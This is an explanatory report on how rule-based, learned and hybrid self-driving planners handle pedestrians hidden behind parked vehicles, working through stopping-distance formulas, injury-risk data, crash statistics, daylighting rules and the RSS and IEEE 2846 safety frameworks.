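# Hidden pedestrians and the limits of rule-based and learned planners in self-driving cars

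## What a self-driving car does when part of the street is hidden

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old who had run out between two stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

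By then, engineers had worked for years on encounters in which a person walks or runs into the road from behind a parked van, a bus or a queue of traffic that had hidden them from the car's sensors. Human drivers face the same problem, but each chooses the speed of one car and is individually responsible for it. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that the developers of automated cars choose the speed for a whole fleet in advance.

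### From sensors to brakes

For about two decades most self-driving cars worked as a chain of separate programs, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) collect readings, and a localisation step matches these against a map to find the car's position. Perception software detects objects in the readings, labels them as cars, cyclists or pedestrians, and estimates each one's position and speed. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning software uses the forecasts to choose a path and a speed, which control software turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. Researchers call the car whose decisions are under discussion the ego vehicle, and the part that chooses its path and speed the planner.

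Each stage works from what the previous stage passes along. If a van blocks the sensors' view of a child, perception has no object to list, prediction has nothing to forecast, and the planner receives a road that looks free, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Unless the system keeps a separate record of the places the sensors cannot reach, the planner cannot distinguish "no pedestrian detected" from "no pedestrian there". Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, note that many prediction models use a single high-confidence forecast and often leave out road users who might come out of unseen areas.

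An end-to-end model merges the stages of driving software into one neural network. The network takes in camera images (in some designs also radar, laser or audio data) together with the car's own motion and its route, and puts out either steering and acceleration or a short path for a controller to follow. Engineers train the whole network at once, using errors in the final driving output to adjust every stage, including the processing of raw images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with such a network. Despite the name, end-to-end models today mostly have some internal structure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that many influential systems keep internal maps of lanes, objects and occupied space. These systems count as end-to-end because their designers train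 those parts to serve the final plan.

When the links are merged, the child is still missing from the camera image, but a network might in principle learn from its training that a row of vans outside a school calls for a lower speed, even when it detects no one. Whether networks actually learn this has to be tested by experiment.

### Behind the van

Suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h past a row of parked vehicles, and a child is about to cross from just beyond a parked delivery van. The van blocks the line of sight between the car's sensors and the child. This is called occlusion. The hidden region is roughly a wedge that begins at the van's outer edge and widens behind it. Its shape depends on the number and position of the sensors and on the size of the parked vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues stress that even a small wedge can conceal a child. As the car moves forward, the wedge swings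 round and more of the space beyond the van comes into view.

Emergence is the moment when the child first becomes visible to the car. It can happen because the child steps past the edge of the van or because the car has moved far enough to see around it, and often both contribute. So the car's path and speed partly determine when emergence happens.

Measuring this moment requires a stricter rule. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) call it "exposure" in *OnCue*. They simulate a sensor 2.3 metres above the road and draw five lines from it to the centre and corners of the hidden road user. The road user counts as visible in a frame if at least one line is clear within 80 metres. Exposure occurs at the first of three visible frames in a row, spaced a tenth of a second apart.

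Researchers usually express how hard a pedestrian's emergence is to handle as time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if car and pedestrian continue at their present velocities. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built test scenes in which a pedestrian comes into view with a TTC between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds. For the car at 30 km/h, that puts the child's crossing point about 9 to 17 metres ahead of the bumper.

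### Hidden is different from detected late

A pedestrian in plain view of the sensors may still be detected late because it is dark, the sun is low, or the software needs several frames to recognize a shape as a person. Better cameras, more training images or faster computers can shorten that delay, but they can't reveal a child behind a van. Other cars or roadside equipment could help by transmitting what their sensors pick up, where such equipment exists. Otherwise, the self-driving car can only drive differently before the child appears. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, in the Santa Monica case, its system "immediately detected" the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. If that account is accurate, the child was hidden rather than detected late.

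Nyberg and colleagues separate the two problems by assuming that the car perceives everything within its line of sight perfectly, so any failure comes from planning. Ma and colleagues separate them experimentally. They inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recordings of real traffic so that each one came out of hiding on a collision course with a simulated reference car. A program then searched up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres for one that avoided the crash. They label an encounter "reactive" if some manoeuvre works when the car begins it as the road user emerges, and "anticipatory" if the program finds a safe manoeuvre only when the car starts earlier, at the moment the road user would have come into view had the obstacle been transparent.

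Ma and colleagues then ran several planners on 61 anticipatory pedestrian encounters, once with hidden people masked from the planner and once with the obstacles made transparent to it. A simple planner that responds only to observed traffic hit the pedestrian in every masked run and in 7.2% of the runs with transparent obstacles. The failure in every masked run is partly due to selection, since they chose encounters in which a similar car could not avoid a collision once the pedestrian emerged. The drop to 7.2% is more informative because the planner and its brakes stayed the same, so seeing the pedestrian earlier was enough to prevent most of the collisions.

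Some collisions with hidden pedestrians are avoidable, though. Ma and colleagues screened 515 generated encounters of all types, of which 463 were reactive and 51 anticipatory. These proportions reflect how the researchers generated the scenes, so they don't show how common each type is on real streets. Unlike any car on the road, the search program had the future movements of everyone in the scene and reacted instantly. When the researchers delayed its response by half a second, 18% of the previously avoidable pedestrian encounters no longer had a safe manoeuvre.

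### What the planner is missing

A planner approaching the van does not know a hidden pedestrian's "existence, state, and intentions" (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026, *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*).

Chen and colleagues represent existence, meaning whether somebody is behind the van, as a variable that is either 0 or 1. Its value affects whether the car has any reason to slow down.

A hidden person's state, meaning their position and movement, affects how much the car has to slow. A child one metre from the car's path would reach it in 0.7 seconds at 5 km/h, the speed of the child dummy in a standard test by the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast, and at 10 km/h the time falls to under 0.4 seconds. A planner tuned to the test dummy would therefore overestimate the time available by a factor of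 two for such a child.

Intentions concern what the person does once they and the car can see each other. A child may keep going, freeze in the lane, turn back or start running. Chen and colleagues' model includes the distance at which an approaching car prompts the pedestrian to start moving, so the car's behaviour and the pedestrian's are linked even before the pedestrian emerges.

The car resolves these unknowns at different times. It can tell whether a pedestrian is there once one steps into view or once it sees that the whole gap is empty. One image shows where the person is, but estimating their speed takes a few more frames. Their intentions remain uncertain until they have left the road. A planner that waits for a pedestrian to appear before responding therefore still has to deal with uncertain behaviour, and has less time to do it. Chen and colleagues contrast a reactive car, which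 keeps its speed until the pedestrian appears, with a proactive car, which slows before passing the same obstacle.

### Three families of planner

In a rule-based planner, engineers define the car's behaviour with explicit conditions, limits or worst-case assumptions. For example, Graubohm and colleagues limit the car's speed so that it could still stop if someone were about to cross from any unseen space large enough for a person.

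A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches. In imitation learning, a network copies recorded driving. Reinforcement learning has the network try out actions, usually in simulation, and uses a numerical reward to strengthen the ones that turn out well.

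A hybrid planner combines learned components with explicit models, search or safety checks. For instance, a network might propose a path, and a safety filter of the kind Nyberg and colleagues describe would test it against worst-case movements by other road users. If the path fails, the filter switches to a fallback, such as braking.

These labels describe only the planner. A car with a rule-based planner normally still uses neural networks to recognise pedestrians, and an end-to-end model becomes a hybrid once engineers add a separate safety check on its output.

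### A rare event in a common place

Driving has what engineers call a long tail: very many kinds of event, each too rare to be well represented in driving data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search of 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult situations. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of what it had found, leaving 0.03%. Encounters with pedestrians are one of the 11 categories in that remainder, and only some of those will involve a pedestrian who was hidden.

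Parked vehicles line many city streets, so occlusion is common, even though a case like the van and the child is classed as a rare event. The amount of occlusion varies from place to place. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports 34% more street parking in San Francisco and Phoenix than in the company's earlier area around Chandler, Arizona. The two cities also had more double-parked delivery trucks, and Waymo added test scenes to match, including one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a box truck.

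An occlusion rarely hides a person who then steps into the road at the wrong second. Ma and colleagues checked 33,648 short recordings of real traffic. In 18.3% of them, the recording car met a hidden road user who could have reached its path, but none of these encounters produced a conflict that met their criteria for a test. When they replaced the recording car with their simulated reference car, three conflicts occurred, with 4.0 to 6.7 seconds from emergence to contact, which is ample time to brake. These counts include vehicles and cyclists and miss anyone who stayed out of sight for the whole recording, so they don't directly measure how often a parked van hides someone, but they fit the everyday impression that it rarely does.

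So caution usually looks unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one van in 10,000 hides a child about to step out, and that slowing for a van adds three seconds to a trip. A car that slows for every van is then delayed by more than eight hours in total for each child it meets. If the figure is one in a million, the delay is about 35 days. Whether slowing is worth the delay depends on the true frequency, on how much harm slowing prevents, and on how we weigh a child's injury against other people's time. Human drivers in effect accept some of this risk. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually slow to a crawl beside parked vehicles in case a child is there.

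Rarity also affects what ends up in the data. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, uses clips selected by a language model, which was instructed to accept a clip only if the unusual element clearly changed the car's behaviour. This rule includes clips in which the car hesitates because its view is blocked, but excludes those in which it passes a van at a steady speed, even if a child was standing behind the van.

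### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Recordings contain few of these encounters, so researchers construct them. Luo and colleagues rebuilt real streets as three-dimensional scenes, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who comes out from behind it. They paired each scene with a control that had the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Without the controls, a planner that brakes for every parked vehicle would get an excellent score.

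Luo and colleagues then tested planners in two ways. In open-loop testing, the researcher gives the planner a fixed moment from a recording or a scripted scene and scores the path it plans, without carrying out that path. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives, and its choices change what happens next. The team used the open-loop method to check, at fixed points before and after the pedestrian emerged, whether the planned path would hit the pedestrian, and ran complete closed-loop drives on 163 of its scene pairs.

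Open-loop scoring is easy to run and repeat, and most often it measures how closely the planned path matches what the recorded driver did. Guan and colleagues warn that it cannot measure whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and that it can reward a model for extrapolating from the car's current motion while neglecting the images. This is a serious weakness for hidden pedestrians, because the recorded driver usually drove straight on past the van, so a planner that does the same scores well. A planner that fails to slow on the approach also faces no later penalty, because the next test moment puts the car back at the recorded position and speed. A bad approach speed carries over to the moment the pedestrian emerges only in closed-loop testing.

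Closed-loop tests are imperfect too, because simulated sensor images differ from real ones and the other traffic may not react as people would. Ma and colleagues replayed recorded vehicles along their original paths, so a following car could not brake when the self-driving car slowed for a hidden hazard. In their tests on natural recordings, planners they had trained to be more careful around occlusions came into contact with other road users more often, mostly because following vehicles ran into them. Most of that increase disappeared when the researchers let the following vehicles brake.

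## Sight distance, reaction time and braking

Whether a car can stop for a child who has just come into view depends on four quantities: its speed v, the gap d from its front bumper to the line along which the child is crossing, the delay t before the brakes take hold, and the deceleration a once they do. During the delay the car covers vt metres. Braking to a standstill takes another v²/2a metres. The car stops in time if these two distances add up to no more than d, and solving that condition for v gives the highest safe speed:

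v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

Graubohm and colleagues derive the same formula as a speed limit for automated cars passing parked vehicles. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a 10-metre gap allows a speed of about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h), and a 5-metre gap about 5.8 m/s (21 km/h).

A car going faster than that hits the child. It has d − vt metres left when braking starts, and each metre of braking takes 2a off the square of its speed, so

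impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

If vt is larger than d, the car hits the child at speed v, before it starts braking. With a 5-metre gap, a car at 8 m/s travels 4 metres during the delay and hits the child at about 6.9 m/s. A car at 6 m/s travels 3 metres and hits at about 2.0 m/s. Driving 2 m/s slower on the approach makes the impact almost 5 m/s slower.

The relation is this steep partly because a faster car has less of the gap left when its brakes engage. Braking also takes the same amount off the square of the speed in each metre, so it slows the car more per metre when the car is already slow. The first metre of braking from 8 m/s slows the car by only 1.1 m/s, to 6.9 m/s, whereas the last metre before a standstill slows it by 4 m/s. The faster car hits the child before it reaches the metres in which braking would slow it most.

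For the car at 8 m/s, brakes that are 25% stronger would lower the impact speed from 6.9 to 6.6 m/s. A 25% shorter delay would instead lower it to 5.7 m/s, and approaching 25% more slowly would lower it to 2.0 m/s. To avoid the collision at 8 m/s through quicker reactions alone, the car would have to cut its delay from half a second to an eighth of a second.

Reaction time still makes some difference. Brockmann and Unger (2026), in *PKW–Fußgänger-Unfälle in Deutschland*, a study of German police data, put the stopping distance of a human-driven car at 30 km/h at about 14.5 metres. With the figures above, the self-driving car needs 8.5 metres. But its assumed half-second reaction time already includes most of the gain from faster reactions, and the remaining delay is hard to remove. Graubohm and colleagues note that software may classify and track a new road user in 0.4 seconds or less, but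 the delay continues until the brakes act. Braking force also takes time to build up. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, model this as a steady rise, which adds about as much stopping distance as a pure delay half as long.

Graubohm and colleagues choose more cautious values, a delay of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², which lower the safe speeds to 6.6 m/s for a 10-metre gap and 3.9 m/s for a 5-metre gap. They add that deceleration can fall below 1 m/s² in winter. At that rate, a 10-metre gap allows no more than about 4 m/s, even with the half-second delay.

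### Impact speed and injury

In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match national injury figures and fitted curves for the probability of injury at each impact speed. The risk of a serious or fatal injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h.

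They also publish the formulas behind the curves. The table applies the serious-injury formula to a car with a 5-metre gap, a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², keeping the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front at the sample average.

| Approach speed | Distance left for braking | Impact speed | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s (7 km/h) | 2% |
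| 7 m/s | 1.5 m | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) | 6% |
| 8 m/s | 1.0 m | 6.9 m/s (25 km/h) | 11% |
| 9 m/s | 0.5 m | 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) | 17% |
| 10 m/s | none | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) | 25% |

The first row is the least certain, because the sample has no crashes below 5 km/h and the average impact speed was 43 km/h. The curve rises faster at higher speeds. Michigan Public's *Study shows height of car's front affects severity of pedestrian injury* (2024) reports from the same research that reducing crash speed by about 5 mph can cut the risk of serious injury from 50% to 32%. Vehicle height also matters more at high speeds. At 56 km/h the risk was 52% for a car of median height and 91% for a median pickup truck, but at 24 km/h the two risks differed by about 1.5 percentage points.

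Monfort and Mueller left out everyone aged 15 or younger because the front of a vehicle strikes a short person differently, so the table can't be used to predict outcomes for children. When the bonnet's edge is above a pedestrian's centre of gravity, the vehicle strikes the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward into its path. An ordinary car may well hit a small child this way, as a pickup truck hits an adult.

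### How often something blocked the view

Children are also hurt most often in this kind of crash. Brockmann and Unger looked at German crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which a car killed or seriously injured someone crossing a road in a built-up area. About 15% of them (251 crashes) involved an obstructed view, mostly harming children. Parked cars blocked the view in 70% of these, and buses or trams at stops in the other 30%. Among injured children, a view blocked by parked cars was the cause in 28% of cases for those under six and 21% for those aged 6 to 14. In the older group, another 18% of cases involved school buses, public buses or trams.

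British police record obstruction less often. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), a government factsheet, covers fatal and serious collisions with pedestrians between 2020 and 2024. Officers noted that stationary or parked vehicles had obscured the driver's view for 6% of the vehicles involved. The figure covers all kinds of pedestrian collision, not only crossings in towns, so one would expect it to be lower. The factsheet also warns that officers assign these factors quickly and largely by opinion.

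The German figure could be too low as well. Brockmann and Unger say their analysis covers crashes for which the driver was mainly to blame, which would leave out many in which a child ran into the road. In their separate breakdown of 1,732 serious crashes for which police mainly blamed the pedestrian, 18% involved a pedestrian who had stepped out suddenly from behind an obstruction.

Berlin's statistics office, the Amt für Statistik Berlin-Brandenburg, counted 103 injury crashes in 2025 in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. They injured 115 people, 41 of them (36%) seriously, and killed nobody. In crashes where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere without watching the traffic, 23% were seriously injured, but seven people died. Shorter gaps and less braking could explain the higher share of serious injuries, but so could the victims' ages, and the numbers for one city are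 small.

### What sets the gap

The formulas take the gap d as given, but it depends on the street and on how the car drives. Suppose the side of a parked van is s metres from the side of the passing car, and a pedestrian walks straight out at speed u, close against the van's front. They come into view as they pass the van's side and reach the car's path s/u seconds later. If they get there exactly when the bumper does, the car was s/u seconds away at emergence, so

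gap at emergence = v × s/u

For a car at 8 m/s with a side distance of 1 metre, the gap is 5.8 metres for a child walking at 5 km/h and 2.9 metres for a child running at 10 km/h. The car covers 4 metres in its half-second delay, so it hits the running child at full speed. A pedestrian who steps out any later hits the side of the car instead. Graubohm and colleagues point out that no speed prevents this, since people can run into the side of a stationary car.

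The time s/u does not depend on the car's speed. A slower car gets no extra seconds after emergence, but it needs fewer of them to stop. Putting the gap into the stopping condition and dividing by v gives

v ≤ 2a(s/u − t)

With the walking child, a side distance of 1 metre allows a car speed of 3.5 m/s, 1.5 metres allows 9.3 m/s, and 2 metres allows 15 m/s, which is above most urban speed limits. With the running child, no speed is low enough at 1 metre, and even 2 metres allows only 3.5 m/s. The allowed speed therefore depends heavily on the pedestrian speed that engineers assume. Koç and colleagues draw their simulated pedestrians' speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. About a fifth of those pedestrians would cover 1 metre in less than half a second.

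Most people do not walk that close to the van. When someone crosses a little further on, the car can see them sooner, past the van's front corner. Suppose the sensor is L metres to the side of the van and D metres short of its front end, and the pedestrian crosses g metres beyond that end. Along the pedestrian's path, the sensor can then see gL/D metres behind the line of the van's side. If g is 1 metre, L is 2 metres and D is 10 metres, the pedestrian becomes visible 20 centimetres before reaching that line. Graubohm and colleagues use the same relation to work out how far back a person must stand for the van to hide their whole body.

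The length of the van does not appear in any of these expressions, but it affects what the car could see earlier, while the pedestrian was still on the pavement. For example, a car with a roof sensor 2 metres behind its bumper travels at 8 m/s and passes 1 metre from a van that is 2 metres wide, while a pedestrian walks across 1 metre beyond the van. If the van is 6 metres long, the pedestrian disappears behind it about 3.2 seconds before reaching the car's path. Behind a 12-metre bus, they disappear about 4.0 seconds before. In both cases they reappear 0.9 seconds before reaching the car's path. Software that keeps track of people after they go out of sight could use the earlier view, but there might be no such view past a long unbroken row of parked vehicles.

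Small differences in detection distance can have large effects. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulated a pedestrian walking out from between two parked cars at 0.84 m/s. A planner that kept track of hidden areas detected the pedestrian at 6.5 metres and stopped to let them cross. Another planner, still at its initial speed, detected them at 5 metres and missed them by 0.3 metres. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the extra 1.5 metres raises the highest speed from which a car can stop in time from 5.8 to 7.0 m/s.

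### Seeing the pedestrian sooner

Slowing down for a possible hidden pedestrian can leave a car unable to pass the obstacle blocking its view. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk hidden by a large stationary vehicle. The planner, which allowed for an unseen pedestrian, slowed the car to about 2 m/s. The steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds, so it could no longer find a path around the vehicle, and the car got stuck behind it. A simpler rule, which set the speed according to how much of the area was hidden, got the car past but let it speed up too early, and the car narrowly missed the pedestrian.

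Moving sideways gives the pedestrian further to walk and the sensor a better angle past the van. Graubohm and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call side distance the most important measure against occlusion, and some planners choose their path partly to improve the view. The width of the street limits how far the car can move. In one of Graubohm and colleagues' scenarios, oncoming traffic leaves the car only 0.325 metres from the parked vehicles, a distance that a walking child covers in under a quarter of a second. A visible pedestrian can also reduce side distance. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a pedestrian who has come out from an occlusion and stopped at the centre line. The car passes slowly and as far from them as its lane allows, which moves it back towards the kerb.

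A sensor on the front corner furthest from the van lets a car see around it without moving over. With the same van and walking pedestrian, and a car 2 metres wide travelling at 8 m/s, a sensor in the middle of the roof, 2 metres behind the bumper, first detects the pedestrian when the gap is 7.2 metres. The car then still hits the pedestrian at 3.6 m/s. The sensor on the far front corner detects the pedestrian at 8.2 metres, which is just enough to stop. A sensor on the near front corner detects the pedestrian only at 6.8 metres, because its narrower angle outweighs its position further forward. None of these positions helps much if the pedestrian walks right against the van. Graubohm and colleagues note, however, that a roof sensor might confirm long in advance that nobody is there if the parked cars are low, with flat bonnets, which a sensor at bumper height could not do.

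Radar can sometimes detect a person behind a parked car, because its waves can pass underneath the car and reflect off the road. At 8 m/s, each tenth of a second of extra warning adds 0.8 metres to the distance available for stopping. However, the echoes are faint and easy to confuse with reflections from wheels, kerbs and metal objects, so a planner that brakes for every weak echo will often brake when no one is there. Low-floored buses leave little space for the waves to pass underneath. Radar also picks out moving people largely by how fast they approach or recede, and a person crossing at right angles does little of either.

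Another car or a roadside unit with a clear view could transmit the pedestrian's position. At best this would match Ma and colleagues' runs with transparent obstacles, in which most of the collisions disappeared. Real signals would help less because they need another sensor in the right place, they arrive late, and a position error of half a metre can make a child standing on the pavement appear to be in the road. The absence of a message also does not show that the space behind the van is empty, unless the car knows that a working sensor is covering it.

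Cities can also remove the obstruction. Traffic engineers call a parking ban next to a crossing "daylighting". California's version prohibits parking within 20 feet (6.1 metres) of the approach side of a crosswalk (MyNewsLA, *LA Parking Enforcement Launches Daylighting Rules*, 2026). The law took effect in 2025. Police began issuing fines in 2026 after a grace period (ABC7, *Police across California now writing citations for violators of new parking restrictions*, 2026). For the car with the roof sensor, moving the van from 1 metre to 6.1 metres before the crossing point increases the gap at emergence from 7.2 to 13.4 metres, enough to stop from about 11 m/s.

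The evidence from human drivers is less clear. New York's transport department, NYC DOT, noted that little research had linked daylighting directly to injuries and ran its own study. According to its testimony, the study compared 756 locations before and after daylighting, from 2019 to 2021, with similar intersections. Daylighting with physical barriers, such as posts or granite blocks, improved safety, though other measures could do as much or more. The department's leaders also argued that a general parking ban near intersections would increase injuries. A city council data team disputed this, according to Streetsblog (2025). It found "no statistically significant association" between daylighting and more injuries, and accused the department of including dangerous spots and places without any daylighting in its analysis. The New York data don't establish whether bans without barriers reduce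 or increase injuries. Self-driving cars might benefit more than human drivers, since they can be programmed not to speed up when the view opens, but this can't be tested with the New York data.

Daylighting also works only where people use the crossings. Brockmann and Unger found that a quarter of the serious crossing crashes in their data happened at zebra crossings or traffic islands. The rest happened elsewhere along the road, where parking usually remains legal.

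## Hand-written rules and worst-case guarantees

The simplest rule-based planner brakes only for road users that the perception software has detected. At each planning step it projects each one forward, usually at its current velocity, and brakes if a projection crosses the car's own path within a given number of seconds. Ma and colleagues tested a planner of this type, and it hit the hidden pedestrian in every masked run.

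Engineers can make such a planner more sensitive, but this only helps once the pedestrian is visible. If a child walks out at 5 km/h with 1 metre to go to the car's path, a half-second delay leaves only 0.22 seconds of braking, which takes less than 2 m/s off the car's speed. To do better, engineers have to write a rule that applies before anyone is visible.

### Slowing down near parked vehicles

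The most direct rule of this kind is a fixed limit, such as "drive no faster than 20 km/h within 2 metres of a parked vehicle". It needs only one number and software that recognises parked vehicles. In the earlier example of the walking child, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², slowing from 30 km/h to 20 km/h before the child appears reduces the impact speed from about 6.3 m/s to about 3.4 m/s.

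But 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) is rarely the right speed for passing a particular van. With the walking child, the previous section's formula allows only 3.5 m/s at a side distance of 1 metre but 15 m/s at 2 metres, so the limit is too high at 1 metre and far too low at 2. If the child runs at 10 km/h, it is too high at both distances. The limit also means that every 500 metres beside parked vehicles takes 90 seconds instead of 60, usually with nobody hidden there.

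Engineers could add conditions to the rule, such as a lower limit near schools or beside buses at stops, but each condition needs its own threshold, and the conditions overlap. Graubohm and colleagues avoid this by calculating the speed limit from the distance and shape of each hidden space. They argue that an explicit limit like this is useful in practice because engineers can trace what it does and evaluate it separately from the rest of the car. In their simulation, a car on a 50 km/h road passes 1 metre from a large parked camper van. The calculated limit starts to slow the car about 20 metres before the van and drops below 1 m/s for a short stretch. It stops applying just before the car's front is level with the van's, because a sensor on the car's front corner can by then see round the van.

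### Phantom pedestrians

A calculated speed limit handles one kind of street layout. A more general method is to place an imagined, or phantom, pedestrian in the unseen area, which the planner treats as real. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes phantom pedestrians from phantom vehicles, which always drive along a lane. The software traces the boundary between seen and unseen ground, finds the point on it nearest the car's path where a person would fit, and puts a phantom pedestrian there with a speed and a direction towards the road. The rest of the planner needs no change because it already avoids pedestrians.

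Narksri (2022), in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, says the method's strengths include needing little computation and showing the risk explicitly in the plan. The method also adjusts to the geometry, because a phantom pedestrian behind a van 2 metres away has further to walk than one behind a van 1 metre away.

A slower phantom can be more dangerous than a faster one, which makes it hard to choose a worst-case speed. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the phantom's crossing line and travelling at 8 m/s, so it arrives in 1.25 seconds. The car's path is 2 metres wide, and the phantom starts 1 metre to the side of it. If engineers choose a running speed of 10 km/h as the worst case, the phantom has crossed the whole path after 1.08 seconds, and the planner lets the car drive on. But a phantom walking at 5 km/h would be in the path from 0.72 to 2.16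 seconds, and the car would hit it.

One remedy is to use many phantoms. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes planners that represent hidden road users as sample points with different positions and speeds. A finite sample can still miss the combination of position and speed that matters. Phantoms remain in use, and *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines them with software that tracks the unseen areas over time.

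### What RSS and IEEE 2846 assume

All these methods require deciding which hidden pedestrians the car has to allow for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS defines a safe distance between each pair of road users and a "proper response", usually braking, for when the distance becomes unsafe. If the two collide, a road user who didn't respond this way is responsible.

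For a visible pedestrian standing in a residential street, the RSS paper's example values are a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 m/s². The pedestrian could move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius. On a road where cars have priority and pedestrians have a pavement, RSS lets the car assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run into the road. If somebody does run out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake.

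Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the car to allow for a hidden road user moving at any possible speed, except where this would produce an "unreasonable situation". A situation is unreasonable if, for example, the hidden road user was moving faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. They make this exception because assuming that any unseen position could contain anyone moving at any speed leads to "over defensive, non natural driving". For a child behind a parked car, they conclude that the car may assume the child will not dart out in front of it.

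They also prove that no collisions can occur if every road user follows the rules. In the van example, that includes the child, so the proof no longer applies if the child runs out. RSS then requires only the normal proper response from the moment the child becomes visible.

Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's explanations of this case hard to reconcile. According to a 2018 Mobileye document, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who came out of an occlusion if it stopped accelerating once the pedestrian was visible and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that the speed condition may require the car to drive below 10 km/h near occlusions, even before anyone has appeared. The framework therefore seems to allow normal speed past the van in one text and to require near walking pace in the other.

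According to Graubohm and colleagues, German law lets drivers trust others to follow traffic rules only if those others are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement. RSS does not make this distinction. A car cannot tell whether a hidden person is an adult, so the assumption that nobody will dart out is hardest to defend for children, whom a van also hides most easily.

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE issued IEEE 2846, a standard that specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must contain. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), these assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. For each of a set of common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities that a model must bound, such as speed, acceleration, braking, change of heading and response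 time. One scenario involves hidden road users, but it takes place at an intersection. No listed scenario specifically covers a pedestrian between parked vehicles away from an intersection, though engineers may combine the listed scenarios into others.

IEEE 2846 specifies which quantities need a bound but leaves developers to choose the values, and the choice matters a great deal. The next table applies the previous section's formula to some pedestrian speeds that IEEE collected from published studies. In each case, the pedestrian walks straight out, close against a van, with 2 metres between the van and the car's path, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay.

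| Assumed pedestrian speed | Where the value comes from | Highest safe car speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) |
| 1.8 m/s | Fastest walking in a laboratory study | 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 2.5 m/s | Average peak speed when jogging | 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) |
| 4.0 m/s | Fastest jogging in a laboratory study | Standstill |
| 12.4 m/s | Fastest running | Standstill |

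Engineers can take the bounds from recorded traffic instead. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) did this in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video contained 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario they took the highest value recorded. Across 4,416 cases, pedestrians walking alongside a car moved sideways at no more than 0.22 m/s. If that were the limit for a person hidden behind a van, they would need 4.5 seconds to cover 1 metre, and a car could pass any van without slowing.

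However, that scenario includes only pedestrians whose paths never cross the car's, so anyone who stepped out is missing from it. Certad and colleagues treat people crossing without a crosswalk as a separate scenario with its own bounds. When a pedestrian is hidden, engineers have to decide which scenario applies, and that choice may affect the car's speed more than any measurement does. Three hours of video also can't contain many events as rare as a child running out from behind a van.

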